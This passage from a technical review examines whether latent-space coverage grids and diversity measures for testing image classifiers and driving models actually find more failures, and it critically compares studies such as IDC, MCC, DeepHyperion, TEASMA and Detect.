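where w̄ is the average code and ψ is between 0 and 1. Two people judged 25 failure-inducing images per setting. On MNIST, the share they accepted rose from 44% with no adjustment to 80% at ψ = 0.6, then fell to 68% at 0.5. Average visual difference between the accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the accepted share rose from 52% to 68%. With so few images, the best value of ψ is uncertain.

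This adjustment makes rare cells harder to fill. On a Gaussian axis, 3.6% of codes lie above 1.8, but after multiplication by 0.6 only about 0.13% do, because a code must originally have been above 3. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that lowers ψ only as far as each image needs. On MNIST it raised the visual difference to 0.252, but people accepted only 60% of the images.

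### Can a decoder produce failures that depend on omitted details?

A decoder can do this only by accident. Byun and colleagues point out that a generated image depends only on the latent point and the requested label. If the latent space omits a detail, the decoder fills it in the same way every time it receives the same point and label, so the tester can't vary that detail while keeping everything else fixed.

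In the earlier example with three independent features, the model fails only when feature 3 exceeds 1.5, and PCA keeps only features 1 and 2. Converting the two scores back to an input sets feature 3 to its average of 0, so no generated test can fail. A suite of 100 real inputs, one from each cell, would have a 13% chance of revealing the failure. Generated tests are therefore worse than real ones here, although both suites cover 100% of the cells.

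If features 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.8, the generated value of feature 3 rises with axis 1. This value exceeds 1.5 for about one in 10,000 random points, compared with one in 740 real inputs. A tester who deliberately generates points far out on axis 1 could find the failure quickly. A decoder can therefore reproduce an omitted detail to the extent that the kept axes predict it.

A VAE's decoder might draw every 4 with a faint grey gap at the top, the average of open and closed 4s. A classifier might fail on that grey gap, which real digits rarely have, and the tester still wouldn't know how it handles a gap of five dark pixels. If the decoder smooths away fine scratches on metal, the tester can't generate an image that shows them from any latent point.

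Adding independent random noise to each pixel wouldn't help much, since it rarely forms a scratch. A decoder with a separate random component for texture could vary such details, but the grid would not record which details it had varied. Berthier and colleagues' solver can change any pixel of a real image, including details the axes don't capture, but its target doesn't guide those changes in a useful way. A tester who already suspects a particular detail can also alter it directly in several real images from the same cell.

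## Does covering more of the grid find more failures?

A high coverage score could mean that a test suite is varied or that it finds many failures. These claims need separate evidence, because a varied suite can still miss the few conditions under which a model fails. The evidence for variety is fairly good, though it comes from experiments that did not count failures. On dSprites, IDC mostly responded more to new features than to extra images of the old kinds, and on EMNIST, MCC distinguished suites containing one digit from a suite containing all ten.

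The strong coverage hypothesis is that test suites with higher coverage find more faults, with at least a moderate correlation between the two. It comes from research on ordinary programs and predates neural-network testing. Byun and colleagues report that it holds only weakly for real programs, and that nobody had yet evaluated it for the coverage criteria used on neural networks.

### Larger suites raise both numbers

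The main difficulty in testing the hypothesis is suite size. Adding tests to a suite never lowers its coverage on a simple grid or the number of failures it finds, so the two rise together even if the grid is unrelated to failures.

Suppose a tester uses IDC's three-way coverage with 20 bins per axis, and all 8,000 combinations on each set of three axes are equally likely. The model has several faults, and one input in 2,000 triggers each of them, regardless of where that input lies on the grid. For n random tests,

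expected coverage ≈ 1 − e^(−n/8,000)

expected share of faults found ≈ 1 − e^(−n/2,000)

Eliminating n gives

share of faults found ≈ 1 − (1 − coverage)⁴

| Random tests | Coverage | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.8% | 39.3% |
| 4,000 | 39.3% | 86.5% |
| 10,000 | 71.3% | 99.3% |

Coverage predicts the share of faults found almost perfectly here, but only because both depend on n. If the tester replaced 4,000 random tests with 4,000 spread more evenly over the grid, coverage would rise but the expected number of faults found would stay the same.

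Dola and colleagues' experiment relating IDC to failures has this problem. They divided one latent variable of a VAE into 20 bins and built 20 test suites. The first suite contained every test image in the first bin, the second added every image in the second bin, and so on until the twentieth contained the whole test set. They did this for each useful latent variable, and recorded each suite's three-way coverage and the number of its images that a model got wrong. The Spearman correlation between these two measures, which compares only their rank order, was between 0.99 and 1 for all the models and VAEs. On ImageNet, with a VAE that had 33 useful latent variables, it was 1.

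This result was almost inevitable because each suite contains the one before it, so neither IDC nor the number of failures can fall from one suite to the next. The number of tests would have correlated with the failures about as well as IDC did. The researchers also describe the result in terms of faults, but they counted wrong answers, so a hundred misread crossed sevens would count as a hundred even if a single fault caused them all.

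The curves show that the number of failures kept growing along the full length of each axis. Failures therefore occurred throughout the latent space, and a suite confined to half of an axis would miss those in the other half. This is a reason to spread tests out, but it also means that a single axis gives a tester little help in predicting where failures are most likely.

### How well does IDC predict the faults a suite detects?

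Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues tested IDC independently in *TEASMA*. They wanted to predict, before paying to label a test suite's images, what share of a model's faults the suite would detect. Their method draws 300 subsets of the training set at each of several sizes, from small ones that detect almost no faults to large ones that detect nearly all. It calculates each subset's coverage and the share of faults it detects, then fits a curve that predicts the share from the coverage. A tester can apply the curve to any new suite for the same model.

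The researchers compared four scores on eight combinations of model and image collection:

- IDC, using β-TCVAEs and without the out-of-distribution filter, since all the images came from the original collections.
- Two versions of surprise coverage, which measures how unfamiliar an input's activations are compared with those of the training inputs, divides that single number into 1,000 bins and counts the bins reached. One version uses distances and the other uses estimated likelihoods.
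- A mutation score, which measures how many mutants a suite exposes, counting each class separately. The mutants were copies of the trained model with altered weights, neurons or layers.

On the training subsets, all four scores had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.98 with the share of faults detected. The subsets varied in size, which probably explains why such different scores did equally well. The scores differed when the researchers applied the fitted curves to subsets of the test set and compared the predicted shares with the actual ones.

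| Score | R² | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.94–0.99 | 0.95–1.23 | 9 points |
| Surprise coverage (distance) | 0.90–0.99 | 0.81–1.67 | 17 points |
| IDC | 0.90–0.99 | 1.10–1.62 | 18 points |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood) | 0.79–0.99 | 1.48–8.32 | not calculated |

R² measures how closely the actual shares follow a straight line when plotted against the predictions, and the slope is the steepness of that line. With a slope of 1.5, a prediction of 40% corresponds to an actual share of about 60%. IDC's slope was above 1 every time, so it predicted too few faults. The last column gives the root mean square error, which ranged from 6 to 25 percentage points for IDC. Those errors are large if the prediction is meant to decide whether a suite is ready to use.

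The researchers suggest that IDC's error arises because IDC is independent of the model. An image raises IDC whether or not the model gets it right. Models get more training images right than test images, so a training subset contains fewer faults than a test subset with the same coverage. A curve fitted to training data therefore predicts too few faults in test data.

Even on training data, the relationship between coverage and faults varied in form. For IDC, a straight line fit best for three of the eight combinations, and a curve or a series of steps fit best for the rest. The relationship varied more visibly for mutation scores, where a score of 0.8 went with 20% of faults detected for one model and 80% for another. A tester therefore can't interpret a raw score as a detection rate without fitting a curve for that model.

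The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, the number of tests, so it is unclear how much better IDC predicts the share of faults than a simple count would. In the invented example, the count alone would predict it perfectly. IDC's advantage over the mutation score is mostly speed, since the mutation score took about eight times as long to apply.

### Nine models and a limit of 10,000 tests

A better experiment limits the number of tests and compares how many failures different ways of choosing them find. Byun and colleagues did this with nine models, training three network designs separately on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the Udacity driving images. They assembled a pool of test images for each dataset. The MNIST pool had 90,500 images from EMNIST and a corrupted version of MNIST. The CIFAR-10 pool had 88,000 images, some from a newly collected set and the rest from a corrupted one. The Udacity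 pool had 55,262 frames, recorded in different circumstances from the training frames.

For each criterion, a program went through the pool in the same random order, kept every image that reached a new target, and stopped at 10,000 images. The researchers repeated the selection with the images the model was least certain about first. The table gives the range over three models and, for MCC, over both the five-bin and six-bin grids.

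| Selection | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Udacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.0–11.5% | 11.2–11.4% | 16.0–17.4% |
| MCC | 7.1–7.7% | 11.2–11.7% | 30.9–65.0% |
| Most uncertain first | 31.0–41.0% | 24.5–43.3% | 55.7–78.3% |
| Most uncertain first, with MCC | 20.1–28.9% | 21.4–40.2% | 31.1–68.6% |

(The published table gives one of the random CIFAR-10 figures as 1.1%, which is almost certainly a misprint for about 11%, so the range above omits it.)

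These figures fit much better as the percentage of all the failures in the pool that a suite contains than as the percentage of the suite's tests that reveal failures, which is how the researchers define them. A random 10,000 images make up 11.0% of the MNIST pool, 11.4% of the CIFAR-10 pool and 18.1% of the Udacity pool, and should contain about those shares of the failures. Failure rates should also depend on the model, but the random figures for the weakest and strongest CIFAR-10 models are 11.4% and 11.2%, even though their accuracies on test data were 69% and 86%. The plots also fit the first definition better. For the weakest CIFAR-10 model, the scale runs to 7,000 failures, whereas 24.5% of 10,000 tests would be only 2,450.

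If two suites are the same size, the ratio between their figures is the same under either definition, so the comparison with random selection is still valid. MCC found about a third fewer failures than random selection on MNIST, about the same number on CIFAR-10, and between 1.8 and 3.7 times as many on Udacity.

The definition matters more for criteria that ran out of new targets before reaching 10,000 tests, because a short suite contains few of the pool's failures even if it is well chosen. Neuron coverage scored as little as 0.1% on MNIST, although the researchers say the first tests it selected revealed failures at a very high rate. On Udacity, progress on the five-bin grid levelled off early. If the grid's suites were short, MCC's advantage per test was larger than these ratios suggest.

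### Why MCC helped on the driving images and not on the digits

MCC keeps one image per cell, so it thins out crowded cells and keeps nearly every image in sparse ones. Whether this finds more failures depends on where the failures are.

Suppose a pool has 10,000 images. Half are in 100 crowded cells with 50 images each, and the other half are in 5,000 sparse cells with one image each. MCC keeps 5,100 images, one from each cell. If the model fails on 5% of the images in crowded cells and 20% of those in sparse cells, the pool's failure rate is 12.5%, but the failure rate of MCC's suite is 19.7%. If we swap the two rates, the pool's failure rate is still 12.5%, but the suite's falls to 5.3%.

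The Udacity pool probably resembled the favourable case. Its steering angles were distributed very differently from those in the training data, and its images looked different too. Byun and colleagues note that criteria designed to give higher scores to inputs unlike the training data, including neuron boundary coverage and MCC, did well on it. If most of the frames were routine and the model failed mainly on unusual ones, selecting one frame per cell would remove many easy, repetitive tests.

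The MNIST pool may have resembled the unfavourable case, partly because it included corrupted digits. An encoder trained on clean digits may have no axis for blur or noise, and may place many corrupted images in the same few cells. MCC would then keep only a few of them and discard the rest, although the model might fail on most of them. The researchers did not test this explanation.

On MNIST, the most successful criterion without sorting was based on surprise and found 1.4 to 2.4 times as many failures as random selection. Surprise coverage also counts bins, but along a single axis that measures distance from the training data. One axis related to where models fail can therefore be more useful for finding failures than seven that describe the images in general.

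### Sorting by uncertainty

To sort the pools for the classifiers, the researchers used the entropy of the model's output,

uncertainty = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. It is 0 when the model puts all the probability on one class, and highest when it gives every class the same probability. For the steering models, they ran the network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measured how much the predicted angle varied.

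Sorting alone found more failures than MCC alone for all nine models. It also found more than sorting combined with any coverage criterion. This makes sense because, after accepting one uncertain image, a coverage criterion rejects others that reach only the same targets, even if the model fails on all of them. On Udacity, sorting added little to MCC, at most about six percentage points.

More failures don't necessarily mean more faults, though, because the images a model is least certain about may be many examples of the same few problems. Byun and colleagues tried to account for this by retraining each model with 1,000 of the selected images, since training on a suite that reveals more kinds of faults should correct more of them. They measured performance on other images they had set aside from the pool.

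The results were inconclusive. On CIFAR-10, most differences were one percentage point or less. On MNIST, surprise-based selection gave the highest average accuracy and MCC the lowest, but the order varied between networks. MCC gave lower accuracy than random selection on ResNet-32 (98.9% and 99.1%, against 99.4%) but higher accuracy on Network-in-Network (98.7% and 98.8%, against 98.4%). Sorting by uncertainty did not consistently help, although it had found several times as many failures. The researchers suggest that many of those failures came from the same faults.

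### Does MCC produce a balanced suite?

Byun and colleagues measured variety by a suite's semantic balance, which compares its labels with those of the training set:

semantic balance = 1 − JSD(labels in the suite, labels in the training set)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For the driving images, the researchers grouped steering angles into ranges and treated each range as a label.

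On the Udacity driving images, random suites scored about 0.64 for balance and MCC suites scored between 0.76 and 0.81. Only these results clearly support the researchers' conclusion that MCC gives better balance than random selection. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 pools had the same number of images in each class, so random suites already scored at least 0.97, and MCC did about as well or slightly worse.

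MCC had a more consistent effect after sorting. Sorting by uncertainty made suites less balanced. On CIFAR-10, for example, balance scores fell from about 0.99 to between 0.78 and 0.90. Adding MCC raised the score for seven of the nine models with both grids. For these models, suites built with MCC found fewer failures but had a wider spread of labels.

Labels are only a rough measure of variety. A suite with 1,000 copies of one image per digit would have nearly perfect balance if the training set had equal numbers of each digit. The results show that the grid can correct a skewed mixture of classes, but they give little evidence about variety within a class.

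### Measuring diversity without a grid

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues use a measure that needs no bins. Geometric diversity treats each image's feature vector as an arrow and measures the volume that the arrows span. If the rows of a matrix V are the feature vectors of a suite S, then

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

where det is the determinant. The result is the squared volume of the box with slanted sides that has the arrows as its edges.

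With two images, the box is a parallelogram. The feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and span a square, so G is 1. If the second vector is (0.8, 0.6) instead, the two vectors are closer in direction and G is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the two images have the same features, the box is flat and G is 0.

The researchers took features from VGG-16 and rescaled each one to between 0 and 1. They used the logarithm of the geometric diversity score, G, because G is a determinant and can become too large for a computer to represent. To check that the score responds to variety, they started with sets of 100 images from one class and replaced some with images from other classes, adding one class at a time. The score rose with every added class.

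The measure avoids the exponential growth in cells and has no boundaries to set, but a single duplicate image reduces the volume to zero, so testers have to remove duplicates first. The volume is also zero when there are more images than features, so testers can't score a suite of 1,000 images with 512 features. Because the measure has no maximum or list of targets, testers can use it to rank suites of the same size but not to find out which kinds of image are missing.

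Geometric diversity avoids projection loss and binning loss, but not representation loss in the VGG-16 features.

### Coverage, diversity and faults at a fixed size

Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. Within each size, they calculated the Spearman correlation between a suite's score and the number of faults it revealed, so differences in suite size could not create a correlation by raising both numbers.

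For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, geometric diversity had correlations of 0.25 to 0.39, nearly all of them statistically significant. The relationship is weak, since diversity accounts for only about 6% to 15% of the variation in the suites' ranks.

The researchers also tested seven white-box coverage criteria, including neuron coverage, k-multisection neuron coverage and both versions of surprise coverage. On the same models, these criteria's correlations with faults ranged from −0.30 to 0.36, and most were not significant. They conclude that coverage and faults are not correlated. That conclusion may be slightly too strong for top-k neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that are ever among the most active in their layer. Its correlation was positive in all 20 cases, but significant in only four.

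Random suites of the same size tend to have similar coverage, which makes any relationship between coverage and the number of failures found harder to detect. A suite chosen for very high coverage could still find more failures than these experiments suggest.

The researchers did not include MCC or IDC among their criteria, but one of their checks comes close to testing a projected grid. They used UMAP to project all the test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, including those the model classified correctly, and grouped them into clusters. They counted how many clusters each test suite reached, which is a coverage score with clusters in place of cells. Its correlation with the number of faults ranged from −0.27 to 0.17 over eight combinations of model and suite size. The correlation of −0.27 was significant, but none of the positive correlations were.

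This was meant to check the fault-counting method, so it isn't a full test of the idea. If the images formed only a few large clusters, most suites would have reached nearly all of them. Still, it is some of the most direct evidence on the question, and it gives no sign that reaching more regions of a projected space reveals more faults when the number of tests is fixed.

### Counting faults also depends on a projection

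Nobody can point to the faulty line in a neural network, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate the number of faults from the failures:

1. Run the model on the training and test images and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. Record the VGG-16 features of each failure, and add the correct class and the class the model chose.
3. Reduce these numbers with UMAP.
4. Group the failures with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN, and leave isolated points out.
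5. Count each cluster as one fault. A suite reveals the fault if it contains at least one image from the cluster.

For a LeNet-5 network on MNIST, this reduced 9,270 failures to 85 faults. To check that a cluster has a common cause, the researchers retrained two CIFAR-10 networks with 85% of a cluster's images and tested them on the remaining 15%. Averaged over the ten largest clusters, the retrained networks were right on 67% and 69% of these images, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The original network got every image in the experiment wrong, and a retrained network will correct some of them by chance. The gap of about 39 percentage points is therefore better evidence that images in a cluster share a cause than the accuracy on the held-out images alone.

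Weaknesses in the features and projection still affect the estimate. If VGG-16 or UMAP places two unrelated kinds of failure together, they count as one fault, even if a suite finds both. If UMAP splits a group, the same fault may count several times. Isolated failures don't count at all, so the method may exclude the rare faults that a coverage grid is supposed to help find.

The number of faults can vary greatly between studies. *TEASMA* used the same method on another LeNet-5 network trained on MNIST and found 307 faults. That network had about 96% accuracy on the training set, which implies roughly 2,400 training failures. The less accurate network in the earlier study had almost four times as many failures but fewer than a third as many faults. The networks were different, but the UMAP and HDBSCAN settings probably explain much of the discrepancy, since both studies tuned them separately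 for each model. A detection rate of 60% is therefore hard to compare between studies.

The evidence may also be circular, because geometric diversity and the fault clusters both use VGG-16 features. A suite that is diverse in those features might reach more clusters simply because the clusters are spread out in the same space. The check with clusters of all the test images was meant to address this, and its low correlations make circularity less likely. Counting faults using different features would be a stronger test.

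### What critics of neuron coverage argue

The main criticism of neuron coverage is that raising it doesn't reliably produce better tests. Byun and colleagues cite work by Harel-Canada and others, who generated images to increase neuron coverage and found that higher coverage was associated with fewer failures and less natural images. They also cite Li and others, who argued that the coverage criterion was not responsible for the failures that earlier studies had found with adversarial examples.

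Those earlier studies often tested a criterion by adding adversarial examples to a suite and observing that coverage increased. But Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that this increase doesn't show that a criterion can predict failures on natural images, and that several studies of natural images found no strong correlation between coverage and failures. Adversarial images are designed to cause failures, and they may separately raise coverage by producing unusual activations.

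The same objection applies to a projected grid if its supporters test it only with altered or generated images. IDC's filter removes some unrealistic inputs before they can raise the score, but the remaining cells may still be unrelated to failures.

Byun and colleagues partly defend coverage in general. Sorting by uncertainty works only when a tester has more inputs than the budget allows, and it doesn't measure the resulting suite's quality. A coverage score is supposed to measure how complete the suite is, so it can be useful even when raising it doesn't expose more failures. For example, a tester might select the 1,000 driving images on which a model is least certain and find that almost all show roads at night. The tester would learn little about daytime driving from the failures, but a grid with an axis for brightness would show that the suite had hardly tested it.

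This defence is reasonable as long as the tester doesn't also treat the suite as a representative sample. A suite with one test per cell gives rare and common inputs equal weight. In the invented pool where failures were concentrated in crowded cells, the model fails on 5.3% of such a suite but on 12.5% of the whole pool. To estimate the failure rate in use, the tester would have to weight each result by the share of inputs in its cell, which gives 12.5% on average.

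## Can the axes be chosen to keep what matters for failure?

PCA and VAEs derive their axes from the inputs or activations alone, so any link between an axis and the model's errors is accidental. A tester who already knows something about likely failures can choose better axes. Experts may be able to name the features that matter, or the tester can fit the projection to earlier test results or keep the features that most affect the model's output.

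### Axes that people choose

DeepHyperion's axes are designed by hand, starting with people looking at inputs. *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure and an extended version of the tool, DeepHyperion-CS. Three assessors rated any features they noticed in 30 MNIST digits on a five-point scale, with two assessors for each digit. They then met to agree on definitions and settled on four features: boldness, smoothness, discontinuity (gaps between strokes) and rotation. Afterwards, they rated another 600 digits.

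A program also needs a formula for each feature. The researchers measured boldness by luminosity, the number of light pixels. They measured discontinuity by adding up the distances between the ends of separate strokes, and rotation by the angle of a line fitted through the digit. They kept a formula only if it correlated significantly with the assessors' ratings.

| Feature | Paired ratings within one point | Correlation of formula with ratings |
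|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | 100% | 0.90 |
| Boldness | 100% | 0.67 |
| Rotation | agreed at the meeting | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | 66% | 0.05 |

They dropped smoothness, so the grid has no axis for sharp corners even though the assessors had noticed them. Hand-designed axes can therefore omit features that people think of but can't measure, as well as those nobody thinks of. The axes are also harder to interpret than their names suggest, since the formula for rotation only partly matches what people see (a correlation of 0.43).

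Each rating took up to a minute, so the 660 ratings for the digits took at most 11 hours, plus the meeting and the time to devise formulas. That is manageable for one task, but the work must be repeated for each new kind of input.

### How the search fills the map

DeepHyperion generates its own tests using MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution it has found in each cell. Here the best input is the one closest to making the model fail. For digits, closeness is the model's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class, which is negative when the model is wrong. The search works as follows:

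1. Convert real digits into curves and place them on the map.
2. Choose a digit from an occupied cell and slightly move one of the points that define its curves.
3. Turn the result back into pixels, run the classifier on it and calculate its cell.
4. Keep the new digit if the cell is empty or if the digit is closer to failure than the one already there.

DeepHyperion-CS changes only how the search chooses digits in step 2. It favours digits whose altered copies have often been added to the map.

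MAP-Elites can replace a passing input with a failing one because it keeps searching within occupied cells, which Byun and colleagues' selection program does not do. This makes binning loss less harmful, but the search still does not favor variation in features that have no axis.

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 99.8% accuracy, dividing each of two axes into up to 25 bins. All the starting images were 5s. In one-hour runs, DeepHyperion-CS found failures in more than 200 cells for each pair of axes, significantly more than did two tools that don't aim to fill a map. They also tested a lane-keeping system in a driving simulator, where ten simulated hours produced failures in more than ten cells on average for every pair of axes.

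Counting failing cells favours a tool that is designed to fill cells. A more informative result concerns the cells in which DeepHyperion-CS found failures but the training images had revealed none:

| Axes | New failing cells without training images | New failing cells with only correctly classified training images |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity and luminosity | 101.1 | 60.9 |
| Orientation and luminosity | 19.7 | 19.6 |
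| Orientation and discontinuity | 127.8 | 48.3 |

The last column tests the assumption that a model treats all inputs in a cell alike. The assumption failed in dozens of cells, even though experts had chosen the axes. The test is harsh because the model had already learned from the training images and the search deliberately altered the new digits to cause failures. Some altered digits may also be hard for people to read.

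The researchers also combined many runs to map the share of generated inputs in each cell that caused failures. Thick digits without gaps, for example, were especially likely to cause them. The maps are more useful for debugging than a list of filled cells, but the search had pushed the digits towards failure, so the shares don't estimate how often real digits in those cells would cause failures.

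DeepHyperion's map has no fixed number of cells because it grows when a new input falls outside the current range. DeepHyperion therefore reports the number of filled cells, not a percentage, and rescales maps to a common range before comparing them.

They acknowledge that the tool may miss failures unrelated to the chosen features. For the driving system, they tried to broaden the choice by adding two features of the car's behaviour: how much its steering varied and its average position in the lane. These relate more directly to leaving the lane than the road's shape does, but a tester can't calculate them until the car has driven the road.

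### Fitting a plane to past results

Instance space analysis, which comes from research on optimisation problems, uses the results of earlier tests to choose a two-dimensional projection. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 6,122 simulated lane-keeping tests, in half of which the car left its lane. The paper described each test by 200 features, of which 19 measured the road's shape and 181 summarised readings from the car, such as steering and stability control.

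They first discarded every feature whose correlation with the outcome was weaker than 0.3, which left 16. They then grouped similar features and tried combinations with one feature from each group. For each combination, they used PCA to make a temporary plane and trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict failure from a test's position on that plane. The best combination had ten features, five for the road and five for the car.

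The last step fits the final plane with a method called PILOT, which minimises

‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖², where Z = AF

F contains the features of every test, Y the outcomes, and Z the two coordinates that the projection A gives each test. B estimates the features from those coordinates, and C estimates the outcomes. The first term alone would give the same plane as PCA. The second term penalises planes on which a test's position is a poor predictor of whether it failed.

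If the tester standardises the features and the outcome, this formula gives the outcome the same weight as any one feature. With ten features, the outcome is one of eleven quantities to preserve, so most of the fitting to failures happens earlier, when the method selects the features.

Most of the failing tests were in one half of the resulting plane. Comparing their positions with the features showed that the typical failure occurred on a long straight stretch followed by a sharp curve.

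The researchers also trained classifiers to predict outcomes from the ten features. The best had an F1 score of 0.936 (the score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Using only the five road features lowered it to 0.889. The car's features are available only during or after a run, so 0.889 is the relevant figure for predicting a new road's result without running the test, which is the use the researchers propose. A tester also can't place a new road on the ten-feature plane before running the test, so the plane is better suited to examining an existing suite than to choosing the next test.

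The correlation filter can also discard features that matter. If a car fails at both very low and very high speeds, speed may have no correlation with failure. The filter can miss features that matter in combination too. If the car fails on short roads with many turns and on long roads with few, road length and the number of turns may each have no correlation with failure.

The filter can also remove important features when failures are rare. In the earlier Gaussian example, feature 3 alone determines whether the model fails, but its correlation with failure is only 0.12, so the filter would remove it. If half the sample were failures, as in the lane-keeping data, the correlation would be about 0.91. But to build such a sample, a tester must already have found many failures of that kind.

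### Measuring test suites on the fitted plane

Neelofar and Aleti (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI*, use such a plane to judge test suites for self-driving systems. They draw polygons around dense groups of tests instead of dividing the plane into cells, and calculate three measures:

- the total area that the suite occupies
- the area of the regions where failing tests outnumber passing ones
- coverage, which is the occupied area as a percentage of the area that possible tests could reach

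The reachable area is estimated by first listing every combination of each feature's lowest and highest value. Combinations that contradict strong correlations are then removed. If road length and the number of turns rise together, for example, the combination of a very short road and very many turns is removed. The remaining combinations are projected onto the plane, and an outline is drawn around them. Removing the contradictory combinations addresses a weakness of IDC, which ignores such correlations.

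However, the limits and correlations come from the test suite. If a suite includes sharp bends only at low speed, the method may treat sharp bends at high speed as impossible. The missing tests would then shrink the reachable area and could raise the coverage score. Neelofar and Aleti acknowledge that the empty areas depend on the suite, and suggest taking the limits from the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to operate.

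The tests of the measures used 28,964 scenarios for Baidu's Apollo driving software and 5,639 for a lane-keeping system. Each collection supplied 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios, with the share of failures deliberately varied from 5% to 75%. The area of the failing regions correlated very strongly with the number of failures. Coverage had a moderate correlation that was not statistically significant, and total area had almost none.

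The fixed sample size prevents larger suites from raising both numbers, but the strong result for the failing regions is still almost inevitable. The measure uses failures that the tester has already found, and it counts a mixed region only if failures outnumber passing tests there. As a result, few mixed regions qualify when 5% of scenarios fail, and most qualify when 75% do.

Unlike a simple count, the area of the failing regions can show how widely the known failures are spread, but it doesn't show how good a suite is at finding other failures. Coverage is the closest of the three to a grid score, and its weaker result is consistent with the fixed-size experiments on image classifiers.

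### Weighting axes by their influence

Another approach keeps the PCA axes but gives some of them more weight in the score. Alshareef and colleagues do this with the Bayesian network that Berthier and colleagues built from a model's hidden features. They were concerned that a test suite with a high score might still miss the most important parts of a model. Only two of 256 runs of the original test generator reached 100% coverage.

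To find a feature's weight, they disturb its values and measure how far the Bayesian network's probabilities move from the original ones. They divide this distance by the total for all features, so the weights add up to 1. The weights w_v then replace the equal weights in the earlier formula for feature coverage:

weighted feature coverage = Σ_v w_v × (r_v / m_v)

Suppose a test suite reaches all five intervals of one feature and one of the five intervals of another. Its unweighted coverage is 60%. If the first feature has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the weighted coverage is 84%. If the weights are swapped, it is 36%.

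The test generator then first targets unreached intervals of the features with the highest weights. Alshareef and colleagues report that this generally gave higher final coverage than the original method on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. But the weighted and original scores measure different things, as the example shows, so a higher weighted score isn't evidence of a better test suite.

They give failure counts for only one pair of runs, on Fashion-MNIST. The original method produced 25 new tests and one adversarial example, and the weighted method produced 27 new tests and three adversarial examples. The difference is too small to support a conclusion.

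The weights may also have had little effect on which gaps the tool filled in that run. The tool reached three new intervals, two of which had a weight of 0.0159. The network had nine features with seven intervals each, so each of the 63 intervals would also have a weight of 0.0159 if all the features counted equally.

Weighting can't restore anything that PCA discarded. The weights also measure a feature's influence within the network, not its connection to errors. For example, a network may rely heavily on sleeve shape to classify clothes and use it correctly every time.

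### Choosing latent features by sensitivity

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) introduces Detect, a tool that selects features of an image generator instead of axes of the tested network. The generator, StyleGAN, controls each image through 9,088 numbers called channels. One channel might mainly change a face's eyebrows and another the lighting.

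For each generated image, Detect estimates how strongly a small change in each of the generator's channels would affect the tested model's output. It keeps the 15 channels with the largest estimated effects in each coarse or middle layer and the top five in each fine layer, then changes them one at a time. In the main experiment, a channel counted as influential if changing it made the model's output for the target class fall by more than 40%.

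Finally, a vision-language model compares the images before and after the change and classifies the difference as relevant or irrelevant to the task. For a glasses detector, adding a pair is relevant and raising the eyebrows is not. If an irrelevant change strongly affects the tested model's output, that model is relying on something it should ignore.

Chen and colleagues applied this to two models that detected glasses with similar accuracy, 99.7% and 99.2%. About 65% of the influential channels were relevant for the first model but only 41% for the second. For instance, the first was sensitive to eyebrow height and clothing, and the second to face width and lighting. A black-box grid would give both models the same coverage score on the same images.

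Detect was also much faster than Mimicry, a generator that mixes the latent codes of different images. On the glasses task, Detect took 1.3 seconds per test instead of 97, and its images stayed closer to the originals. Mimicry was better at finding images near the decision boundary of a car detector.

Detect doesn't build a coverage grid, but a tester could use its most influential channels as axes. If a model reacts to lighting, the tester could divide the lighting channel into bins and check that the test suite has images in every bin. But StyleGAN has no encoder, so the tester would need another way to place existing images on those axes.

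The main limitation of Detect is that it counts a feature as relevant only if the feature changes the model's output. Ranking features by influence can reveal those the model shouldn't use, but it tends to exclude those the model should use and doesn't. For example, if a digit classifier's output has close to zero sensitivity to the small gap at the top of a 4, Detect leaves the gap off its list.

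The initial estimate is also local. If the output stays constant until a feature passes some threshold, the sensitivity at an ordinary image is zero, even if the model fails on everything beyond the threshold.

### Failures of a new kind

Fitting axes to known failures can make a tester less likely to notice unfamiliar ones. Suppose a digit classifier has two unrelated faults. One causes failures on 2% of inputs, all with thick strokes, and the other on 0.5%, all with an extreme slant. A random sample of 1,000 tests would contain about 20 failures from the first fault and five from the second.

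An axis fitted to these results would mainly follow thickness. The tester now runs another 1,000 tests from cells where half the inputs fail because of thick strokes. This produces about 500 failures from thickness and about five from slant. Failures have risen twentyfold, but slant's share of them has fallen from 20% to 1%. An axis refitted to the new batch will follow thickness even more closely.

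In this example, the fitted grid is no worse than random testing at finding the slant failures, but a tester who sees a full grid and hundreds of failures may wrongly conclude that the search was thorough. If thick digits were rarely slanted, the second batch would contain fewer slant failures than a random batch.

PlaneSpot's confidence axis similarly depends on errors the tester has already labelled. Hand-designed axes don't depend on past failures, but the people who choose them are likely to think first of problems they have seen before.

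### Using several grids

A tester can reduce this risk by scoring the same suite on several small grids. One grid might use axes fitted to past failures, another hand-designed axes, and a third axes learned by a VAE. Each test needs to run only once, because its cell on every grid can be computed from the same run. Three grids of 100 cells each have 300 cells to cover, whereas a single grid combining all their axes would have a million.

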